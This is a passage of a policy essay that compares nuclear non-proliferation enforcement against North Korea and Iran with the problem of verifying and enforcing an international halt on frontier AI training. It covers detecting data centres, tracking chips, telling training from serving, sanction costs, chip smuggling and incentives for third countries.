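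North Korea built another extension to the original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October 2026, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). With commercial satellite images, analysts at NK Pro, a small news company, could keep up with the UN's inspectors. They reported the upgrades in September, two months before the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told his board about the extension (Zwirko, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, 2026).

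Outsiders know much less about what the plants produce. Grossi said in April that it was "not easy to calculate" the increase in production without a visit (Euronews (2026)). VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, estimated that the Yongbyon and Kangson plants could together make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That would be enough for about thirteen bombs a year, using the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb. The estimate depends on how many centrifuges the halls contain and how well they run, and much of the evidence for that comes from photographs released by Kim's government, which wanted the world to believe that its capacity had grown.

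Inspectors had measured Iran's enriched uranium for years and knew the quantity to a fraction of a kilogram, but the IAEA has not been able to verify any of it since Israel began bombing in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% when the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In a confidential report a year later, the agency said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" (Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026)). Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount of the uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The cylinders that hold it are about the size of a scuba tank, so Iran could have moved them in a few vehicles.

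The IAEA has also lost track of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, whether it was operating, or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in the same tunnels (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

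The strikes damaged Iran's plants, but they also ended the inspections that had shown how much uranium it had. A coalition that bombed a declared data centre would risk losing inspections in the same way. Chips are harder to lose track of than uranium, though, which can be stored in a tunnel until it is needed. Ten thousand H100s in their servers weigh about 160 tonnes. Lorries could remove them in a day or two, but to use them again the owner would need another site with cooling and enough power for a small town.

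### Finding a data centre

Arms inspectors call the observable traces of an activity its signatures. The main signature of an AI data centre is heat, because its chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat that the owner has to remove. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite surveillance is reliable for sites above this size if nobody is trying to hide them.

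The evidence of a large AI site is mostly its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but a site that uses that much power usually has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so towers next to a small building look odd. A site with a thousand H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A hundred fit inside a twelve-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside.

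Electricity records would also be little help in finding a small AI project. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, few enough to check one by one. But a hundred H100s draw about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses each draw that much. Inspectors would also need the local power company's help to read the records, which a hostile government would not allow.

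The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis by an outside researcher, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It shows that a site of that size can be detected, but not how small a site would have to be for intelligence agencies to miss it. Agencies may do considerably better than the researcher did, because they can also use informants and intercepted messages. However, an owner might make detection harder by disguising a site or dividing the work among several places. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site of 100,000 H100s could go undetected, though it would be difficult to conceal.

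Whether satellites are good enough therefore depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals they compared give a figure for the largest permitted training run. MIRI's, at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, is the lowest, another sets 10<sup>25</sup>, and two allow 10<sup>27</sup>. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, sites of different sizes would reach those limits in these times:

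| H100s at the site | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations | Can satellites find it, if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years | No |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years | Doubtful |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Mostly |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days | Yes |

With a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, a project that had to finish within a year would need a site that is very hard to overlook. With MIRI's limit, computers in a container in a car park could break the rule in under ten months. MIRI chose a low limit to leave a wide margin of safety, but satellites cannot detect violations of a limit that low. Any proposal will move towards the same problem if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first against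 hidden sites.

A data centre at today's frontier draws hundreds of megawatts, while Kemp's minimal centrifuge plant for enriching uranium would run on one diesel generator, so the data centre is far easier to find than a bomb programme. A project just large enough to exceed a low limit could be about as hard to find as Kemp's plant.

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because small sites are so hard to detect. Advances in training methods may let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each work as one, so that no single building would look large enough to worry about. As with nuclear safeguards, inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and leave cameras to check that none were removed.

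Public data already provide part of such a count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The 20.2 million must be H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The number of physical chips is different, since one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The estimate is also for the end of 2025, and manufacturers have shipped many more chips since.

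That leaves computing power equal to about 4.5 million H100s without a named owner. Chinese companies have the equivalent of 1.12 million. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies, laboratories, ordinary businesses and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that these government-backed projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. People in the industry already know about much of this remainder. For example, CoreWeave, an American cloud company in that group, has 850 megawatts of data centres, enough for about 850,000 H100s.

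Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further tracing, and they treat that number as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If one owner had all of them in one place, which is unlikely, that owner could reach MIRI's limit in 42 minutes.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location and user may not be. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of the world's computing power, though it looked only for large sites. The ownership count credits rented chips to the cloud company, so a French or Emirati project that rented from Google would appear as part of Google. The main figures also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites a highly uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. That is too few to change the balance between the United States and China,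 but a smaller country could do a great deal with that many.

The hardest chips to count would be those that third parties already owned when an agreement started. The IAEA faced a similar problem when it inspected South Africa's dismantled programme. It had to reconstruct past production from old operating records, and it succeeded because the government wanted it to. A third party that wanted to keep its project would not give inspectors this help.

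Informants may be more useful than either satellites or inventories, as they probably were at Natanz. Scher suggests paying them. The American financial regulator gives people who report fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Offering asylum to an informant's family might persuade someone in a dangerous country to come forward. But Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are data centres and chips. A project with thirty loyal employees also has far fewer potential informants than a nuclear programme with thousands.

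### Telling what a site is for

Analysts who find a large data centre outside the agreement still have to work out whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with a permitted one. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe this problem in terms of distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If a weapon looks just like its civilian counterpart, other states need more intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

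Outsiders can distinguish civilian from military uranium enrichment only moderately well. Centrifuges serve both purposes, so analysts have had to infer a plant's purpose from its scale. When President Obama announced the discovery of Iran's Fordow plant, he said its size and configuration did not fit a peaceful programme. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year.

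Progress is much easier to judge once inspectors are inside the plant, because uranium leaves traces they can measure. In January 2023, swabs they took at Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the 60% Iran had declared. Iran attributed this to unintended fluctuations. Whatever the cause, the swabs detected a brief change that involved very little material.

Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces for traces of uranium, but training an AI model leaves no such residue in a data centre. The same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next. The evidence of training consists of files and activity records, which the owner controls. Training and serving use electricity and networks differently, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to use measurements like power consumption to tell them apart if a capable government were trying to mislead the inspectors.

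One of the more promising proposals is to wire a data centre so that it can answer questions but can't efficiently train a large model. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. Text passes easily through a slow connection, so each group could still answer questions, but training one large model across many groups would be inefficient because they would have to exchange enormous quantities of numbers. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would need to enter the building and return to check the cables, which a non-member can refuse to allow.

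From outside, then, analysts would be working with tests that are sometimes wrong, and the number of innocent data centres makes the errors more serious. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose that a test flags 95% of forbidden projects and also flags 5% of innocent sites by mistake, and that exactly one site is guilty. With N sites in all, the chance that a flagged site is the guilty one is

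0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × (N − 1))

Among 20 sites, the test will flag about one innocent site on average, so a flagged site is guilty about half the time. Among 500 sites, the test is just as accurate but will flag about 25 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged site is guilty falls to about 4%. Among the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, that chance would be between about 5% and 1%.

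A new uranium enrichment plant attracts attention because few countries have any. But data centres are ordinary commercial buildings, and third countries are building more of them for ordinary reasons.

More tests help if they fail for different reasons. If a second test of the same quality flags the same site, the chance that it is the one guilty site among 500 rises from 4% to 42%, and a third raises it to 93%. But two tests that both depend on electricity use could wrongly flag the same aluminium works. Wide membership would also help, because inspectors could clear members' sites and leave fewer suspects. At a 4% chance of guilt, a government has good reason to ask for an inspection but not to launch an airstrike.

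### Judging how far a project has got

Governments have often misjudged how soon a rival would build a nuclear bomb. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes the American record as uneven, with some programmes further along than estimated and others further behind. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. At the end of the Second World War, American intelligence had thought 1953 the most probable date. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected it to take the Soviets twenty years, and President Truman thought they would never manage it (War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*).

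The United States first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and later overestimated it. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a much larger programme than American agencies had suspected. That surprise made analysts reluctant to underestimate Iraq again, and in 2002 most of those agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. IAEA inspectors returned that winter and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States invaded two weeks later despite this report, and found none either.

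North Korean missiles are a more recent example. When President Trump took office, he was told he would have at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead, according to a New York Times article that Good Authority discusses. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile that July, less than six months into his term.

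In nuclear cases, anyone who knows how much enriched uranium a country has and how many centrifuges it is running can at least calculate how soon it could have enough for a bomb. Building the weapon takes further work that is harder to observe, but the time needed to produce the material sets a minimum for how long getting a bomb will take.

An analyst who knew how many chips an AI project had could do a similar sum. Ten thousand H100s running for a hundred days at 40% efficiency perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly half of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. That gives a ceiling on the project's training compute, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do. A weak team might waste most of those operations, while a strong one might start from a downloaded model and produce something more capable than GPT-5. No amount of compute corresponds to superintelligence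 the way 25 kilograms of uranium-235 corresponds to a bomb.

Outsiders struggle to establish how many chips even well-known companies have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates the computing power of five leading developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It relies partly on the developers' own disclosures about their electricity supply, along with financial filings and analysts' reports, none of which a secret project publishes.

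Once a developer releases a model, anyone can test it, and for open-weight models the results arrive within days. That is too late for a coalition that wanted to stop the release. Testing before release requires the developer's cooperation, and Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties even then. Inspectors must be sure they are testing the real model and not a weaker one, both sides must trust the computers that run the tests, and the tests must measure the abilities that matter. Secure hardware may solve part of the first two problems, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. They think the science of evaluating models is in its early stages.

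The senders would therefore have to decide with much less evidence than they had against Iran. If they waited for clear evidence of a dangerous ability, the project might already have succeeded. If they acted on the number of chips alone, they would sometimes attack a project that was years behind, and the owner could plausibly say it was building a translation service.

### What inspectors would learn along the way

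Inspection would reduce most of these uncertainties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. The three technical methods are security features inside the chips that could record what they do, separate devices that could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors whose readings of things like power use could be compared with the declared work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

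Baker and colleagues think that any one of the six verification methods, fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence of compliance. As of 2025, the technical methods still needed substantial research, and a determined state could probably have got around them. The methods that depend on people were closer to ready, but it was unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Detecting a third party's project poses a further problem, because intelligence work is the only method they list as possibly feasible without the other side's agreement.

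A government might refuse inspectors for reasons unrelated to cheating. Vaynman and Volpe's second idea is integration, or how closely a technology is tied to the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. The more integrated the technology, the more inspectors learn about other things while checking compliance. An enrichment plant is largely separate, but a large data centre may hold bank records, medical files, trade secrets and military software on the same machines.

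Inspectors might also get close enough to the model weights to copy them. Baker and colleagues therefore work hard on methods that would let inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the model, the data or the code. They also warn that careless verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it.

Governments that fear inspections will be used for spying have a precedent. In the 1990s the United States used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The revelations in 1999 helped discredit the inspectors and showed that Iraq's complaints about spies were partly true.

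Even treaty members hesitate to use intrusive powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

Under the nuclear treaty, a government that turns inspectors away breaks an obligation and gives others a reason to suspect it. A third party outside an AI agreement would have no such obligation, so the great powers could infer much less from its refusal. A French company asked to admit American and Chinese inspectors could reasonably refuse even if it had nothing to hide, because it would be opening its data centre to the governments of its largest competitors.

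## Commercial value: what enforcement costs and who profits from evasion

Even after a great power finds a forbidden project, stopping it costs money. Spies and inspectors account for some of the cost, but most of it is lost business. Sellers lose the market for the controlled goods themselves, such as centrifuge parts or AI chips. If the countries imposing sanctions move to general sanctions, everyone who trades with the target loses that trade too. The value of the finished product may not be a direct loss to those countries, but it affects how much the target will spend to evade the rules and how many others will help.

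### What the senders gave up in North Korea and Iran

Few buyers of the goods on the nuclear control lists wanted them for enrichment. A maker of vacuum pumps or high-strength steel sold most of its output to ordinary factories, so it lost little by turning down an order from a centrifuge plant.

North Korea's wider trade was small as well. It exported $468.59 million and imported $2.66 billion in 2025, according to South Korean trade agency figures in *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (The Korea Times, 2026). Exports had been $1.77 billion in 2017, the year the Security Council banned most of them. China accounted for 98.2% of total trade in 2025, so almost every other government could support the sanctions at no noticeable cost.

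China's trade with North Korea reached $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026 and is on course to pass the pre-pandemic total of $2.79 billion in 2019, according to AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). North Korea's main official exports to China include wigs, false eyelashes and minerals. The customs figures leave out banned goods that cross the border unofficially, stolen cryptocurrency, the wages of North Koreans working abroad, and what Russia pays for help in its war against Ukraine. But even the full amount would be tiny compared with China's foreign trade, which exceeds $6 trillion a year, and China keeps North Korea supplied mostly for political reasons.

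Iran had oil, which is much harder to give up. *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes* (2026), by the Washington energy research group EPRINC, reports that after the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran's petroleum exports fell from a peak of 2.8 million barrels a day to 680,000 by mid-2020, then recovered to about 2 million with the American sanctions still in force. EPRINC estimates that the exports earned $15 billion in 2020 and $41 billion in 2025. South Korea, India, Turkey and Japan were all customers before 2018, but by 2023–2025 China was taking 75–95% of the exports.

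Chinese customs has recorded no Iranian oil since 2022. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Where China Gets Its Oil* cites tanker tracking that puts imports at 1.38 million barrels a day in 2025. Traders relabel the oil, and China imported 1.3 million barrels a day of "Malaysian" crude in 2025, though Malaysia produced only 535,000 a day in 2024. Malaysia announced in July 2025 that it would enforce new rules against illegal transfers between ships, and China's oil imports from Indonesia rose 98-fold over the year.

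The main buyers are small private refineries, which Chinese traders call teapots. They accept the legal risk because Iranian crude costs $8–10 a barrel less than similar oil from Oman. On 1.38 million barrels a day, that saves them $4–5 billion a year. EPRINC's smaller estimate of the discount, $2–4 below the world benchmark price, would still save them $1–2 billion. The sanctions created much of this profit, because the oil is cheap only while cautious refiners refuse to buy it.

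In 2026 a US naval blockade stopped the Iranian crude exports that sanctions had failed to stop. The United States, at war with Iran since 28 February, blockaded Iran-linked shipping in April, suspended the blockade in June and restored it on 14 July. By 1 September Iran had gone about seven weeks without significant crude exports through the Strait of Hormuz, for the first time on record (MarineLink's *Iran Reaches Seven Weeks Without Crude Exports Due to US Hormuz Blockade* (2026)). Even under the heaviest American sanctions, in 2019–2020, Iran had exported some crude every month.

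*The US Blockade of Iran Holds* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the blockade was still holding in late November, with China's crude imports below pre-war levels by about as much as Iran used to export. *Iran Moves an Estimated 180 Energy Cargoes Around U.S. Blockade* (EconoTimes, 2026) estimates that cargoes worth $1 billion, including bottled gas and bitumen, have evaded the blockade in recent months. That is less than two weeks of Iran's oil income in 2025.

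A naval blockade would do little to stop chips, because two large cargo aircraft could carry ten thousand H100s in their servers. At roughly $31,000 each, the chips would be worth $310 million, or about 4,000 times as much as the same weight of oil. Iran, by contrast, needed roughly a supertanker a day to carry its oil exports through a strait that warships can watch. The best place to stop chips is at the few factories that make them, before they are sold.

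### What chipmakers would have to refuse

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion of that, according to *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* (黃, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in as much in two and a half days as North Korea's total recorded trade for 2025, and as much in about a month as Iran's oil revenue for that year.

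| | North Korea | Iran | A third-party AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market for the controlled goods | Small | Small | $107.6 billion a quarter for Nvidia alone |
| Trade that wider sanctions could cut | About $3.1 billion in 2025 | $41 billion of oil in 2025 | For a country like France, over $600 billion of goods exports a year |
| Commercial value of the finished product | None for a bomb | None for a bomb | Large, but uncertain |

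Customers plan to buy even more. Nvidia expects about $130 billion of revenue in the next quarter. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced that they would spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. In February, President Macron announced €109 billion of private AI investment in France, and in May the United Arab Emirates and American companies announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. France and the UAE, two of the most likely third parties, are therefore also large customers, and American companies are helping to build the Abu Dhabi campus.

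These totals exaggerate what it would cost to refuse to sell to one outsider. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the October quarter, about 2.1% of its revenue, and it forecasts higher revenue next quarter without counting any such sales. While memory makers are sold out and other buyers are waiting, Nvidia can sell any chips it withholds from one customer to another, so an embargo costs it little.

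A halt could end the AI boom. The MIRI plan would let companies keep running existing models, so much of the demand for chips would survive, but nobody knows how much of today's spending depends on expecting better models. If orders from members fell, Nvidia and TSMC would have spare capacity, and orders from outside the agreement would become valuable when filling them was illegal. Shareholders, workers and the Taiwanese and South Korean governments would have reason to ask for exceptions. By contrast, no country gave up an industry of its own to join the sanctions against North Korea.

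### How the H200 went back on sale

The United States has already loosened its controls on selling AI chips to China under commercial pressure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, lobbied for months for permission to sell there. He argued publicly that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a strong chip, though less capable than Nvidia's newest.

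Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) describes the terms for selling the chips to China. Officials would review licences one by one. Sellers would have to know their customers and keep the chips from military users, and exports to China could not exceed half the volume sold to Americans. The government would collect 25% of the sale price, or about $600 million on quarterly sales of $2.4 billion, giving it an income from the trade its own agency was supposed to restrict. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, called the decision "nuts".

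The Brookings article defends it with an argument that any embargo on a valuable good will face. If American companies can't sell chips, Chinese companies will take the customers and use the income to improve their own, so the United States will lose the market and eventually its control as well. The article adds that strict controls made sense only if superintelligence was close, and that AI progress seemed to have levelled off. That second claim turned out to be wrong, since progress stayed fast through the rest of 2026. But the argument about lost markets doesn't depend on it, and a government that doubts the danger will find the commercial loss more convincing.

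Later events fit the commercial explanation less well. The American government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then limited imports to reduce Chinese companies' dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips, without giving a reason. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

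After the seller's lobbying opened the market, the Chinese government largely closed it again. China could refuse the chips because Huawei and others can supply part of what its companies need. France or the Emirates would not have that reason to refuse them. An order of 10,000 H200s is small for Nvidia, but it would be enough to pass the MIRI draft's training limit in about three days.

Nuclear exporters gave way to commercial pressure too. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors in a package that included enrichment and plutonium-separation technology. American officials objected strongly, partly because an American company had hoped to sell the reactors. Disputes like this one helped persuade exporting countries to agree on common rules, so that no supplier could win a contract by offering riskier technology. But there were few such contracts, and each took years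 to negotiate, whereas chip companies take orders every day.

### Smugglers and the price of a banned chip

Some companies will pay extra for goods they can't buy legally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is wide because so little is known about the smuggling. At $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion, more than North Korea's entire recorded trade.

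Prosecutors have found some of the trade. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth about $390 million, which may have contained Nvidia chips. On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The same day, Trump announced the new policy of licensing H200 exports to China, even as the Justice Department was prosecuting people for shipping H200s there.

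A little arithmetic shows why seizures alone may not stop smuggling. Suppose a smuggler buys chips at the normal price, resells them at a markup of m, and loses a share q of them to customs. The business breaks even when

(1 − q) × (1 + m) = 1, or q = m / (1 + m)

With a markup of 50%, a smuggler can lose a third of the chips and still recover the purchase cost of the whole shipment. With a markup of 100%, which is about what vendors in Shenzhen were asking for Nvidia A100s in mid-2023, the smuggler can lose half. These figures leave out transport, bribes and the risk of prison, all of which reduce the share a smuggler can lose before the trade becomes unprofitable. But stricter enforcement makes chips scarcer, which raises the markup and offsets some of the additional losses.

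There is a limit to what buyers will pay for smuggled chips, because they can use Chinese chips or rent foreign ones instead. The new American limits on renting to Chinese companies will probably make smuggled chips more valuable. At the late-November rental price, a B300 in continuous use would bring in about $63,000 a year. A company that can earn close to that has a good reason to pay well above the normal price for a chip.

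There seem to be no reliable figures for the profit on a single diverted centrifuge part, but we can compare the size of the deals. Libya is thought to have paid Khan's network around $100 million over several years for the makings of a complete enrichment plant. The chip network that American prosecutors described in December 2025 handled at least $160 million of goods in about eight months. Diverted servers also have more potential buyers. Khan had three known state customers for centrifuges, whose parts are useless to anyone who isn't building a cascade, while thousands of companies could use a diverted server as soon as it arrived.

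Countries that depend on open trade also have reason to tolerate smuggling, even when they have no quarrel with the countries imposing sanctions. All of these trades have a link to Malaysia. A factory there made centrifuge parts for Libya, apparently without knowing their purpose; tankers transfer Iranian oil in nearby waters; and Chinese companies have rented restricted chips in its data centres. Strict checks would catch a few dishonest customers but delay many others, and the government has legitimate business at its ports, factories and data centres to protect.

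### Whether a forbidden model could make money

People who doubt that a halt would last often say that nuclear weapons have no commercial use and advanced AI has an enormous one. The claim about nuclear weapons is nearly true. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging reservoirs and putting out gas-well fires. Article V of the NPT promised other countries a share in the benefits of such explosions, but nobody built a lasting business on them. Enriched uranium does have a commercial market as reactor fuel, but a country can buy the fuel without owning an enrichment plant.

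Supporters of a halt reply that a banned AI could not be sold openly either. A company that advertised a model far better than any permitted one would reveal that it had broken the ban. Members could then block its service, and banks and app stores could refuse to deal with it. The illegal model would also have to compete with permitted models, some of them free to download. Its commercial value therefore comes only from its improvement over those models, and is much less than the value of AI as a whole.

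This reply works well for a company inside the agreement, where training the model would be a crime, but less well for a third party. A French company could sell a new model legally in France, and the government could use it in hospitals, tax offices and the army. The owner could also keep the model private and sell what it produces. An import ban on AI services would miss drugs or software designed with the model's help, because the model can't be identified from the product.

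A forbidden model's advantage over permitted ones would also grow during a long halt. In the first year, it might be only slightly better than the free permitted models. If one outsider kept working for ten years while everyone else stopped, its model might do work that no permitted model could do at any price. Better compliance elsewhere would therefore increase what the one remaining developer could earn.

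The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that companies in member states would pay to comply while outsiders undercut them, and would then lobby their governments to stay out of the coalition or leave it. Outside companies would lobby against joining because they would keep the profits if their models succeeded but would not have to pay for the damage if a model killed everyone. The team expects this reluctance to spread, since even responsible companies don't want to compete with less responsible ones. Its proposed ban on importing outsiders' AI services is meant to protect members' companies as much as to punish outsiders.

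### Why an AI company has more to lose than North Korea

Because AI is commercially valuable, the countries imposing sanctions also have something to threaten. North Korea had little foreign trade even before 2017, and its government could let ordinary people bear the losses. A commercial AI developer needs customers who pay every month, banks to process the payments, investors, rented computers and engineers who can work almost anywhere. Most of these people and resources are in countries that would probably belong to the agreement.

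American sanctions have stopped a large technology company before. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had shipped American goods to Iran and North Korea and then misled officials about how it had disciplined the staff involved. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it. Within a month ZTE said its main operations had ceased. It got the ban lifted in July by paying a $1 billion fine, putting another $400 million in escrow and replacing its board, which was faster than any sanction on North Korea has forced it to give in over twenty years.

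Huawei is a counterexample because it survived after the United States cut it off from American technology. Its revenue fell by about 29% in 2021, but it had a huge home market and a government determined to keep it alive. A developer in a small country would be closer to ZTE's position, unless its government was willing to pay for everything the developer had lost.

An agreement that included the Netherlands could put pressure on a third-party project such as Mistral through its investors. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. But the investment also gives ASML a financial reason to argue against that pressure.

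Staff are another weak point for AI projects outside the agreement, and the MIRI plan targets it. Member countries would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, equip or work on banned research anywhere in the world. The plan would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make it more expensive for an outsider to hire them. Unlike North Korea's weapons scientists, Mistral's engineers can resign and move to California. Researchers could also leave member countries to join an outside project, and the MIRI team worries that even a few leading ones could make a big difference there.

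This pressure works best on businesses. A government that ran its AI project like a weapons programme could do without customers, foreign investors and advertising. Sanctions might therefore close commercial projects, whose owners publish their results and have something to lose, but leave secret state projects running.

Extending the sanctions from a company to its country would cost the countries imposing them far more. France exports over a thousand times as much as North Korea, and a general embargo on France would hurt its neighbours nearly as badly as France itself. Credible threats against a rich third party would have to be narrow, covering chips, cloud services, payments to named companies and visas for named people.

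### Compute as a reward for joining

The nuclear powers offered rewards as well as threats, but the rewards were slow to arrive and often disappointing. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, which an international consortium was to build. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after years of delays, and the consortium never finished either reactor. Even a completed reactor provides only electricity, which a country can get in other ways.

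The supervised computing that the MIRI plan promises members would be a better offer. A country could start using the coalition's clusters over the internet within days, in nearly every part of its economy. At the late-November rental price, renting 10,000 B300s for a year would cost about $630 million, more than North Korea earned from all its recorded exports in 2025. The coalition could also withdraw access at once if a member cheated, whereas nobody can take back a finished reactor. The supervisors would still have to distinguish approved work from forbidden training.

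Small countries may also need help with the costs of membership. Monitoring takes people and intelligence they don't have, and the expense is large relative to their economies. The MIRI team wants the United States, China and other large economies to join early and do most of the monitoring while it is most expensive. The team also points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so the two could offer them a great deal besides computing.

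There is some evidence that access to American technology can change a third party's behaviour. G42, the Emirati technology group behind much of the Abu Dhabi campus, had close ties to Chinese companies. In late 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments. But G42 only had to change suppliers, not give up its ambitions, and it expected to get more advanced AI as a result.

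A halt would require a larger sacrifice. France and the Emirates can already buy or rent chips, so supervised access would seem generous to them only after the coalition had cut off the alternatives. They would also have to trust the suppliers to keep their word, and less than three years after making its deal, Iran lost the sanctions relief it had been promised. A country that mainly wants to use AI might accept those terms, but one that wants its own frontier AI companies would be giving them up for a service that Washington or Beijing could switch off.

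## When the target is a great power's own client

The fifth premise is that the great powers would stay united against a forbidden project even when it belonged to a friend of one of them. Such a project usually would belong to a friend, because most of the countries that could run a frontier AI project are friends of the United States, and several also do business with China.

Friendly countries depend on a great power in different ways, which affects how far it can control them. An ally has a treaty promising military help, as South Korea has with the United States and North Korea with China. A client may depend on a great power without a treaty. Taiwan's defence treaty with the United States ended at the start of 1980, but Taiwan still relies on American weapons. A proxy does work that a great power would rather not do openly. A host has a great power's companies on its territory and earns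 money from them. A customer buys from a great power but may be able to buy elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates is an American client, host and customer, and it also buys from China.

The great power in these relationships is the sponsor. A sponsor that uses trade, aid or a veto to shield its client from sanctions is a protector, or what sanctions scholars call a black knight.

### Why China and Russia voted to sanction their friends

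North Korea is the only country with which China has a mutual defence treaty. Yet China, like Russia, voted for every round of nuclear sanctions the Security Council adopted against North Korea from 2006 to 2017. Both also voted for the sanctions on Iran, although China was buying Iranian oil and Russia was building Iran's first nuclear power station.

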